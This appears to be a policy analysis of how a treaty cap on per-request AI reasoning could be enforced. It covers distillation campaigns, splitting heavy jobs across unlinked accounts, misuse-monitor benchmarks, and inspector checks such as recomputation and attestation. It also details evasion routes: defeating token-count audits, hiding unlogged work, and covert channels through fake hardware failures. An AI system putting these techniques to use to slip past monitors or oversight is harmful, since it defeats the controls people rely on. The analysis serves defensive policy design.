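In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese AI companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

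The practice grew. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The table, calculated from the report's figures, shows how heavily three campaigns used their accounts and how many accounts each would have needed under a limit of five requests a day.

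| Campaign | Accounts | Requests per day | Per account per day | Accounts needed at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | about 30,000 | 5.6 | about 6,000 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | about 20,000 | about 13 | about 4,000 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 | about 600,000 |

Moonshot was forwarding requests from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. It spread the requests across so many accounts that it would have needed only about 600 more to stay within a limit of five requests per account per day. The same limit would have been a serious obstacle for Alibaba. A strict per-account limit could therefore prevent copying on the largest scale, but the 30-million-token job needs only seven accounts for one day, and each of these companies had well over a thousand.

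These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. No outside body appears to have checked the counts. The campaigns consisted largely of separate exchanges, much like parallel samples, which the companies collected as training data. They show that a determined company can get thousands of accounts, but not that anyone has used a network of accounts to carry one chain of reasoning forward.

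Anthropic's defences have since improved. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, but doesn't know how long its protections will work against new techniques.

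According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the 90% to 99% figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers managed to extract, so it is weak evidence of how many accounts they could still open. Much of the defence depends on recognising requests that try to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Someone splitting a long proof doesn't need to make such requests, because they can continue from an ordinary summary of the work so far.

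The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes one new control that does affect splitting, a restriction on moving reasoning data between accounts. If it holds, a user who changes accounts can't transfer the model's hidden reasoning and has to rely on written notes. The experiments above suggest that this hinders the work, though probably not enough to stop it.

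### What splitting still costs

Splitting a job adds little direct cost. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's network, about $2.30 per million tokens, the 30-million-token job would cost $69 in one piece and $77 split into 34. Extra accounts add to the cost, and failed attempts can too, because Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks since September 24.

Splitting the work can reduce computation, because the model never has to attend to a very long text. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that, for their small model, a million tokens of reasoning takes a seventeenth as much computation when done in chunks. Measuring the cap in FLOP would therefore make it no harder to evade, and might make it easier.

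Delay matters more, at least for serial work. With one account, a job that might have taken seven hours takes a week. That could be too long for someone trying to exploit a software flaw before the vendor fixes it, but it hardly matters to someone whose project will take months anyway. A mathematician who follows the rules waits the full week, while a company with seven false accounts finishes the same day.

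To coordinate the pieces, the user also needs software that saves the state of the work, starts the next request from that state and detects when a request has gone wrong. Agent software already does most of this. Judging what each request passes to the next is harder, because an early summary that leaves out a crucial fact can ruin all the later work, and the user may not find out until the end. Yan and colleagues make the same point about their own method. A skilled team would check its summaries or keep several versions, but a novice might not know that anything was missing.

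The greatest drawback of splitting work is probably the added risk of detection. Every additional account needs its own way to pay and may have to pass an identity check. Anthropic says it can require a check when it sees signs of abuse, and that it bans accounts that fail. Each handover between requests also has to explain the job and the progress so far, so a provider that reads it may learn more about the user's purpose than it would from an isolated step. Whether monitoring can use such clues to link the requests is a separate question. Detection need not end the project, because a user who keeps the latest summary loses at most one request's work when the provider closes an account.

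A patient user with a single account avoids most of this exposure. Thirty-four requests over seven days break neither the cap nor the daily limit, and the user doesn't have to lie. To stop this, a treaty would need a monthly limit on each account's use. A limit below 30 million tokens would also catch a programmer whose agent uses 1.5 million tokens every working day.

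## Can monitoring find heavy work that has been split?

Monitoring can find much of the heavy work that a user splits within one account, because the provider can add up the tokens and read the requests together. It finds far less when the user spreads the work over accounts that the provider can't connect. Unlike a monthly limit on tokens, monitoring lets someone look at what a heavy user is doing, so the provider can stop a prohibited project without cutting off a programmer who uses as many tokens.

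### From a token count to a report

The provider would keep a running total of each account's tokens over the past 30 days, and a second total for any group of accounts that seem to belong to the same person. A total above a set level would trigger a review, even if every request had stayed under the cap. A treaty could also set a reporting level slightly below the cap for single requests, since a user who keeps stopping just short of the cap may be splitting a larger job.

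A program, probably another language model, would first read the account's recent requests and answers. It would pass anything that looked like prohibited work to a person, who could ask the customer for an explanation. That person would then either close the case or stop the work and report it to a national authority.

Suppose the review level is 20 million tokens in 30 days. A prohibited job split into 34 requests of close to a million tokens each, run at five requests a day, would exceed that level on the fifth day, two days before the job was done. A programmer whose agent uses 1.5 million tokens every working day would exceed it after 14 working days. The totals are similar, so the reviewer has to read the work to tell the two users apart.

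Providers already have some of what this monitoring needs. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all keep request logs that they can trace to a customer account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. These systems identify an account, but a bank has to find out more than that about a new customer.

### Why compute is a useful first filter

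Because prohibited work is rare, even an accurate automated reviewer would raise too many false alarms if it checked every request. A provider might receive 100 million requests a day, 10 of them prohibited. If its reviewer caught 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would flag nine prohibited requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, the provider would need about 2,000 people to do it.

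If the reviewer read only the 10,000 requests that used the most compute, it would raise about 10 false alarms. It would still catch nine of the prohibited requests if all of them were in that group. One person could check the flags in a morning.

These numbers are invented, but the condition matters for any real system, because a compute filter doesn't help against harmful questions that a model can answer with little compute. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes, for example, the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A treaty on heavy inference would target projects that need a lot of compute, so the condition holds for them until somebody splits the work.

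Splitting might turn the ten prohibited tasks into 340 requests of a million tokens or less. A cap makes these requests harder to pick out because legitimate heavy users also have to split their work, which could easily produce more than 10,000 requests just below the same limit.

The provider could rank accounts by their monthly totals instead, which would again expose a user who did the whole job in one account. But if the user spread the 34 requests over seven accounts, each account would use about 5 million tokens, a sixth of what the programmer uses. To review those accounts, the provider would have to lower the review level below 5 million. If a million accounts were above that level, the reviewer would raise about 1,000 false alarms. It would probably also catch fewer than 90% of the prohibited jobs, since it would review only a seventh of each job at a time.

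### What monitors find across requests

Published tests suggest that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic, though monitors do better when they can consider several requests together.

The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a short file on each user. It scores every prompt for signs of harm, saves up to 30 of the most suspicious ones and gives them to a language model to judge together. The researchers measured how often the monitor ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for a user's file. A smaller model the researchers had trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

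This monitor needs only one extra model call for each new query. But false alarms rose considerably when harmful users also asked many harmless questions. The harmless questions add to an account's token total, so a monitor that also counted compute would have some protection, although short questions add little. The test also assumed that the provider could trace every query to the person who sent it.

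*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether and when monitors raise the alarm. In its simulated conversations, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests to an agent. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of these tasks when the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. In the invented example, a 10% rate on the heaviest 10,000 requests would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10.

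Even the best monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful action and the end of the task in only about half the cases. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. Early flags would be a serious fault in a system that blocks users automatically. They matter less if a flag only starts a review, although the reviewer then has less evidence. Most monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused to take the first harmful step, so reviewers would spend time on those refusals.

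The benchmark tests monitoring only within single conversations. One model generated all the agents' replies and tool outputs. Pramod and colleagues caution that good benchmark results don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to detect hacking tasks spread over many accounts. It scores each request for suspicion, then converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to block the current request.

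The researchers hid attacks in a stream of harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that judged each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Separate judgement | Grouping across accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% of attacks caught, 2.7% false alarms | 81–87% caught, 2.4–3.1% false alarms |
| 100 | 55% caught, 1.5% false alarms | 66% caught, 1.5% false alarms |

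The grouping monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of requests. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, so some of the attacker's work may have succeeded before the block.

A real service would be much harder to monitor. The invented example has ten million harmless requests for each prohibited one. Brown and colleagues found that grouping offers less of an advantage as harmless traffic grows very large. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, 100 million harmless conversations would produce 1.5 million false alarms.

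A compute filter could help by removing light requests before the monitor starts grouping. It would work only if the pieces of a split job were heavy enough for the filter to keep. Pieces of nearly a million tokens probably would be, but much smaller ones might not. In the experiments on splitting, however, models lost more performance when the pieces were very short. Even when monitoring doesn't find the user, it could therefore make splitting less effective by pushing people toward smaller pieces.

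### Clues that connect accounts

Independent attempts at a problem are the easiest work to split, but they leave an obvious trace because every request contains the same problem. Anthropic found this in the campaigns to copy Claude, in which variations of one prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Over two months in which six people tried to defeat it, the monitor that groups requests across accounts also caught attempts to trick a model into answering forbidden questions, because versions of the same trick appeared in different accounts. Similar prompts are only a reason to look more closely, though, since a class of students may all ask about the same homework.

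A long chain of reasoning split across requests leaves another kind of trace, because the notes carried into each new request are usually the model's own words. A provider that keeps its model's answers could search new prompts for long passages the model wrote for another account. Colleagues who share notes would also produce matches, and rewording the passages would make them harder to find. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on heavy work split between accounts.

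Providers can also use information about accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, coordinated patterns. Anthropic also used internet addresses and other data attached to requests, and traced some accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running.

These were very large campaigns, though, and a job of 34 requests gives a provider far fewer chances to notice a pattern. Resellers make patterns even harder to notice because they mix requests from unrelated customers. Two people who share a payment method or an internet address may only be customers of the same reseller.

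Providers have found smaller operations too. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude against thirty targets around the world and divided the work into tasks that looked like ordinary security checks. Brown and colleagues recount in the 2026 paper that Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Monitoring across requests succeeded in this case, though such detection may come too late to prevent the harm.

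All these methods need some sign that the accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that without one, monitoring can't reliably stop misuse that is split across accounts while wrongly blocking few requests.

### Making accounts harder to get

The remedies they name include reliable ways to link identities, payment, reputation and a cost for each new account.

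Accounts have to be expensive to deter a small team. A refundable deposit of $100 per account would add $700 to a job that needs seven accounts, which is little for a company already paying staff to work on the project. The deposit would be a far greater obstacle to large-scale copying. Under a limit of five requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 600,000 accounts at its peak, which would have required $60 million in deposits.

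Providers could also let accounts earn larger allowances over time. If a new account could use only a million tokens in its first month, the 34-request job would need 34 new accounts to finish within that month. But an honest start-up would face the same restriction and might move to a provider without it. This is a reason to apply the rule to every provider by treaty.

Identity checks would do more to link accounts. A provider could require a passport or company registration before allowing heavy use, then add up the usage of all accounts opened with the same document. People who don't want to give their name to an AI company could use a privacy-preserving credential, another remedy that Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention. In one version, a separate body checks a person's identity once and issues a digital token. The provider can confirm that the token is valid and that its holder has no other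 account, without learning who the holder is.

None of this stops someone from using another customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials. A running total of use could help here, because a sudden increase would stand out even though the real customer had passed every check. Front companies would be harder to detect, especially if a government supplied their documents. Ansari assessed account identification and request tracing against 12 combinations of adversary and skill, and rated them adequate in two, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in six.

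### Bank reports and DNA orders

Governments already monitor payments, which people often split to avoid notice. In the United States, banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and to add together one person's transactions from the same day. Dividing a transaction to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. Banks also check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. The reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which can exchange information with its counterparts abroad.

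A treaty on inference could copy each part of this system. Providers would check heavy users and report high token totals to a national office, the offices would exchange reports, and splitting work to avoid the cap would be an offence.

Ansari considers financial monitoring the closest model for overseeing inference, ahead of drug safety and aviation. Financial monitoring has developed over 30 years in more than 200 jurisdictions, which shows that private companies can check customers on a very large scale. Ansari attributes its survival to cooperation between countries, including shared standards, mutual inspections and a network of national units. Without similar cooperation on AI, a user questioned by one provider could move to another in a different country. But Ansari gives no figures for how much money laundering the system prevents, so the comparison gives stronger evidence that countries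 can run such a system than that the system catches determined evaders.

Ansari also suggests that governments adjust reporting thresholds over time. But the United States kept its threshold for cash at $10,000 for more than fifty years while prices rose about sevenfold. A token threshold, like a fixed cap, would go out of date much faster.

A law against splitting would also be harder to apply to AI than to cash deposits. A series of $9,500 deposits has few innocent explanations, but agent software routinely splits long tasks, and a cap would force everyone with such a task to split it. Prosecutors would need other evidence of intent, such as false accounts.

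Bank transfers are also easier to trace than model outputs. Both banks record a transfer, so an investigator can follow the money from one to the other. A model's answer goes to the user's computer, and no second company records what the user combines it with.

Companies that make synthetic DNA have a problem closer to the one AI providers face. Many of them compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, and a customer might divide an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. DNA companies have an advantage over AI providers because they ship a physical product to an address and can check orders against known sequences, whereas nobody has a list of forbidden reasoning. Even so, they can miss a divided order unless they share information. This suggests that AI providers could miss divided work too, but it isn't evidence that sharing information would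 solve the problem.

### Sharing between providers

If a user divides a job between two providers, each sees only part of the total. To add the parts together, they would need to know that the accounts belonged to the same customer.

The simplest approach is for providers to share information about suspects. Anthropic already passes technical signs of copying campaigns to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. This exposes information about relatively few customers, but it works only after at least one provider has become suspicious, so someone who stays below the review level at every provider may never be noticed.

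A treaty could instead require a register of every heavy user's token total, organised by passport or company number. If the review level were 20 million tokens, the register would reveal a user who had taken 15 million from each of two providers. But it would also show which companies were working intensively and when, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have that information. Providers could reduce this risk by sending only totals above a few million tokens and deleting them after a month or two.

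Ansari points out that a customer in one country may send a request to a provider in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third. The treaty would have to specify which national office receives any report about the request, or each might assume that another was dealing with it.

### Reading customers' work

A token count reveals little about a customer, but the text of a request may contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Ansari describes monitoring the compute and content of queries as "closer in legal architecture to communications surveillance than to financial reporting". Whether privacy laws would allow such detailed monitoring is unclear and may vary by country.

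The hardest case is a contract for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. The provider can still keep token counts, which it needs for billing, so it can still track an account's running total. But when the account passes the review level, reviewers have no earlier prompts or answers to read.

Anthropic has restricted such contracts for its strongest models. According to *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Automated systems check the stored data by default. The policy began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and covered six models by November.

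Anthropic expected its data-retention rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering zero retention. A treaty could remove this disadvantage by requiring every provider to keep data for the same period.

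Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor requests without keeping customers' text themselves. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in stages from autumn 2026. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, although Anthropic's immediate safety checks still apply to every request.

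OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. The main difference is that OpenAI also receives an alert, which contains only the type of risk and its severity. The company can use the alert to decide whether to act against the account.

This difference matters for a treaty because the customer may be the one breaking the rules. A bank would want to know that a thief was using its account, but a company running a prohibited project would have no reason to report itself. A treaty would therefore need alerts to go at least to the provider, and probably also to the national authority.

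However, an alert that contains only a category and a severity is hard to check. Under OpenAI's system, a customer who disputes an alert can choose to share the relevant text, but an innocent law firm might not be free to do so. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how the system works or handles false positives. Neither company said in its announcement whether its system can compare different customers' logs, which it would need to do to find a job split between customers.

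Zero retention already has one legal exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them. A treaty could add another for accounts above the review level. But a reviewer can recognise a prohibited image on its own, while the evidence of a split project is spread over requests that look harmless when they arrive. Preserving that evidence would require storing the text of every account that might pass the level, including the many that never do.

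## Can one state check that another state's providers keep the cap?

One state can check the requests that another state's providers log, but it can't show that no long task ran outside the log. Checking the log would probably expose a company that routinely sold customers more reasoning than the treaty allowed. It would probably miss a government that broke the cap a few times a day for its own purposes, because each breach might need less than half a day on a single chip.

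The monitoring described in the previous section works only if the provider wants to find misuse. But a provider may be helping its own government break the treaty, so inspectors need evidence that the provider can't fake.

### What inspectors have to establish

To conclude that a provider kept the cap, inspectors would have to establish three things:

- No request in the provider's log exceeded the cap.
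- The log gives true figures for every request.
- The provider's chips did no work that is missing from the log.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. Inspectors check that the models and outputs from a state's declared work were produced as claimed and meet the rules. They also look for undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

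### Signed logs and test purchases

Breaches are easy to find if the log is accurate. Providers already record the number of tokens in each request for billing, so a program could read every entry and flag those above the cap. To reveal any later changes, the provider could give inspectors a hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. The provider could also sign the hash with a secret key so that it couldn't later deny sending the hash.

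According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning, which lets their servers recognise it when a customer sends it back. The signature shows that the text came from the provider and that nobody has changed it since. But it doesn't help if the provider itself signs a false figure.

Inspectors could also open ordinary accounts and submit tasks that need more compute than the treaty allows. If the service kept working past the cap, they would have proof of a breach without seeing any company secrets. The test would cover only the public service, though, and a government could have a private one with no cap.

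### Audits of hidden reasoning

The number of hidden reasoning tokens is the easiest figure to falsify, since the customer never receives them. Researchers have designed several audits for these tokens, mainly to protect customers from overcharging.

In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the reasoning into blocks and gives an auditor hashes that commit it to those blocks. The auditor checks whether the meaning of some blocks fits the surrounding reasoning and the final answer. This method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes PALACE, which estimates the amount of reasoning from the prompt and answer alone.

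In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defeated both *CoIn* and PALACE. To defeat *CoIn*, they padded the reasoning with copies of itself, which fitted the answer, and over-reported the tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection. PALACE learns from data that the provider supplies, so they planted a trigger phrase in that data. When the phrase appeared in an answer, PALACE's estimate rose by an average of 247%.

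Hoque and colleagues also defeated a statistical audit in which the customer can read all the reasoning. The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, so the auditor has to allow for some variation. The researchers added 10,000 tokens to the reported count for every tenth request and subtracted 41 from the count for each of the others. The reported total was about 51% too high, but the audit did not flag the discrepancy.

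A provider that wanted to hide a breach of the cap would report too few tokens. Hoque and colleagues didn't test under-reporting as a goal in itself, but it looks at least as easy as what they did test. Against *CoIn*, the provider could leave out most of the blocks and submit only genuine ones. The statistical audit raises an alarm only when counts are too high, so consistent under-reporting would never trigger it. Customers are also unlikely to complain about a bill that is too low. The lost revenue would deter an ordinary company, but a government could cover it.

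Hoque and colleagues argue that the failures occur because the party under audit supplies the evidence, a problem that a better statistical test wouldn't solve. They suggest having a third party rerun requests, or using secure hardware or a mathematical proof to tie the token count to the actual computation.

### Running requests again

For recomputation, the provider hands over the prompt, hidden reasoning, answer and settings for each request the inspectors choose. A trusted computer with a copy of the model then checks whether the model would have written that text.

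Repeating a model's output exactly is difficult because chips round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the type of chip and the number of other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

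Their own method controls the random choices a model normally makes. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the inspector start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and only rounding can make an honest provider's choice differ from the inspector's. More than 98% of tokens matched. When a token didn't match, the method measured how far its total fell below that of the inspector's choice.

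With only 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. It was less reliable when the provider used slightly more randomness and the two sides had different chips. Recomputation requires no extra computing by the provider, and checking a text takes less computation than writing it, because a model can process existing text in parallel, often three to five times as fast as it can generate it.

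*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same approach to stop someone from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the checks left a thief less than 0.5% of the capacity otherwise available, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The checks run on a separate server, so the main service doesn't have to slow down.

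### How many requests to check

Inspectors would run only a random sample of requests again. Let f be the share of logged requests that secretly exceeded the cap, and n the number that inspectors check. If a check always exposes a breach, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1% of requests exceed the cap, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding one in 3,000 checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the service. But if only one request in a million exceeds the cap, inspectors need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance.

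If a provider handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million exceeds the cap, there are 100 breaches a day. If only one of that day's requests exceeded the cap, inspectors would have to check 95 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that the provider commits to the log before inspectors choose the sample, since otherwise it could alter the chosen entries. They also assume that checks never miss a breach or raise a false alarm. If checks caught only half the breaches in the sample, inspectors would need to sample twice as many requests. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per request would produce about 300 false alarms in a sample of 3 million.

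The computation would be feasible. If the average request has 10,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, 3 million checks would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A hundred chips, each sustaining 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, could do that in a little over two days. It would be harder to persuade a state to hand over 3 million of its citizens' and companies' requests.

Recomputation should catch crude attempts to hide long reasoning. Suppose a provider deleted 49 million tokens from the middle of a 50-million-token run and logged the rest. The model wrote the later tokens with the deleted text in its context, so many of them would probably not match the tokens recomputed from the log. Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong models and settings, but not this kind of deletion.

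A more careful provider could do the long run outside the log, put its conclusion in the prompt of a short request, and log only that request. Every token would match because the short request really took place.

The provider could also split one task into 50 requests of a million tokens each and log them under the names of 50 customers. The token counts would be accurate and no request would exceed a one-million-token cap. To find the breach, inspectors would have to compare the content of the requests, as a provider does when it looks for users who split their work.

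### Attestation and mathematical proofs

Secure hardware could show, through a process called attestation, that a provider ran software with the cap built in. Some chips can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, measure it when it starts and sign a statement of what is running. Suppose inspectors had examined the provider's software and found that it stopped every task at 7 million tokens. A valid signature would show that the same software handled a given request, without revealing what the customer asked.

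Much of the technology is already available. Nvidia sells AI chips with these features, and Google rents out machines that support attestation. But Ansari found that none of the four providers examined included attestation in its ordinary inference service. Ansari estimates that a regulator could require it within two or three years.

The model has to run inside the protected environment. Hoque and colleagues point out that if only a token counter runs there, the provider can pass it false reasoning and receive a valid receipt. A provider that wanted a low count could pass the counter less text. Hoque and colleagues also list the cost of attestation at scale as an open question.

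Both states would have to trust the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of ways to check chips during design and manufacture that found no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter the design, tamper with the silicon or swap part of the finished package, and a software update can't repair any of these. Even a trustworthy chip can attest only to its own work, so a provider could attest to its public service while running an uncapped model on other machines.

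Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the need to trust hardware, because a provider could prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. These proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Generating a text of 2,000 tokens takes about 2,000 passes, which would take more than 18 days to prove at that speed.

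### Work missing from the log

To look for unlogged work, inspectors could compare the computation in the log with the amount that the provider's chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In one day, they can do

10,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

If the inspectors' accounts are accurate to 1%, about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day remain uncertain. Generating 50 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active weights takes an estimated 10^19 FLOP, as calculated earlier, so the provider could run about 260 tasks of that size a day in breach of the cap and stay within the margin of error.

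An accuracy of 1% would be hard to achieve. The compute behind a token depends on the length of the text before it and on whether the provider has stored earlier results. Chips also spend time waiting for data, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to estimate how fully a given workload should use its chips.

Methods designed to find large training runs are poorly suited to checking a per-query cap. Baker and colleagues consider rules for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but a task of 10^19 FLOP would occupy one chip for about nine hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explains that an agreement can set a threshold and verify all compute above it. To cover tasks this small, the threshold would have to be less than a day's work for one chip.

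A server with eight chips could do about 20 such tasks a day, if the model fitted on it. A government with access to a provider's weights could run the model outside any provider by copying the weights to a server in an office that inspectors did not know about.

Inspectors could instead try to stop hidden work from being useful by recording everything that leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose installing devices on every external data connection. The devices would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, who could later pick some and require the provider to produce the original data. A separate facility would then rerun the corresponding requests. If all the traffic could be explained, the provider would have no easy way to send out the results of secret work.

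Storage would cost relatively little. A provider with a 100,000-chip data centre would need to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and expect better data management to make storage much cheaper.

The devices would be better at stopping the theft of a model than at enforcing a cap, because a very long task can have a short result. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits can be hidden in each token of ordinary output, because recomputation has to tolerate small differences. A secret 1,000-token answer contains at most about 17,000 bits, so it would fit in 170,000 tokens of ordinary output. At the speeds Cankaya and colleagues assume, a cluster of 200,000 chips writes that many tokens in less than a thousandth of a second.

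Better recomputation could close that channel, but a provider could also pretend that its hardware had failed. It could send about 13 bits with each fake failure by choosing exactly where a response broke off. A cluster of that size could plausibly report 96 failures a day, so sending the answer would take about two weeks, which may be soon enough for someone designing a weapon.

Hidden reasoning stays inside the data centre, so the devices can't count it directly. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that inspectors guard the building against other ways data could leave, such as radio signals and power lines. The parts of the device exist, but the complete design still needs testing in practice.

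### Power meters and satellites

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that power readings alone are a weak constraint on hidden computation, even though every operation uses energy.

The main problem is that the energy per operation varies. It ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending on the data and number format. Even when the inspector knew the format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data. A provider can therefore do its declared work with data that takes less energy to process and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

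Kimpson and colleagues compared an honest run with a dishonest one that did the same declared work and used the same total energy. The dishonest run also performed hidden operations equal to as much as 41% of the chip's declared capacity. They calculate that the true limit on hidden work is at most 116%, and it could exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

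In the 41% example, the declared work took up only about a fifth of the chip's capacity. A chip fully occupied with declared work has no room for undeclared work. Inspectors might therefore ask about a data centre with a lot of spare capacity, although most services have quiet hours.

If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, the upper limit would fall to about 34%. No method of observing clock speed is ready for use, and rerunning the work without one leaves the limit near 100%. Kimpson and colleagues reach 5.9% only by also assuming that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads they measured and that the chip is never completely idle. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, a 5.9% limit would still allow about 1,500 hidden tasks a day of 10^19 FLOP each. This figure is only an illustration, because they measured individual chips and offer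 no formula for a whole facility.

Even a perfect meter would record only the data centre's total energy use, not how much of it went on one person's task.

Satellite images are even less useful for checking a cap. They may reveal an undeclared data centre from its size, cooling equipment or power supply, so Baker and colleagues include them as a supplement to stronger methods. But they can't show what the chips inside are doing, and a single server can run in an ordinary building.

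### What existing treaty proposals would check

The agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would avoid much of this difficulty because it permits inference on existing models. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would locate and monitor most of the world's AI chips, aiming to find every cluster of significant size. They would then check that the chips were doing permitted work, such as inference, and not large-scale training.

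Article VII of the institute's draft treaty would let the treaty's technical body restrict the speed of chips and the connections between them, to help inspectors distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Slower connections can separate these two kinds of work because chips in a large training run constantly exchange a lot of data, but they can't separate long reasoning from short reasoning because both use the same model on the same chips. A state could comply with Article VII and still let one user use a billion tokens on a task.

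*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also discusses a rule closer to a cap, under which software would check all inference for prohibited research. Companies already use such software against other kinds of misuse, so extending it to prohibited research would be fairly easy. According to the paper, it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything, a problem that unlogged work also creates for a cap.

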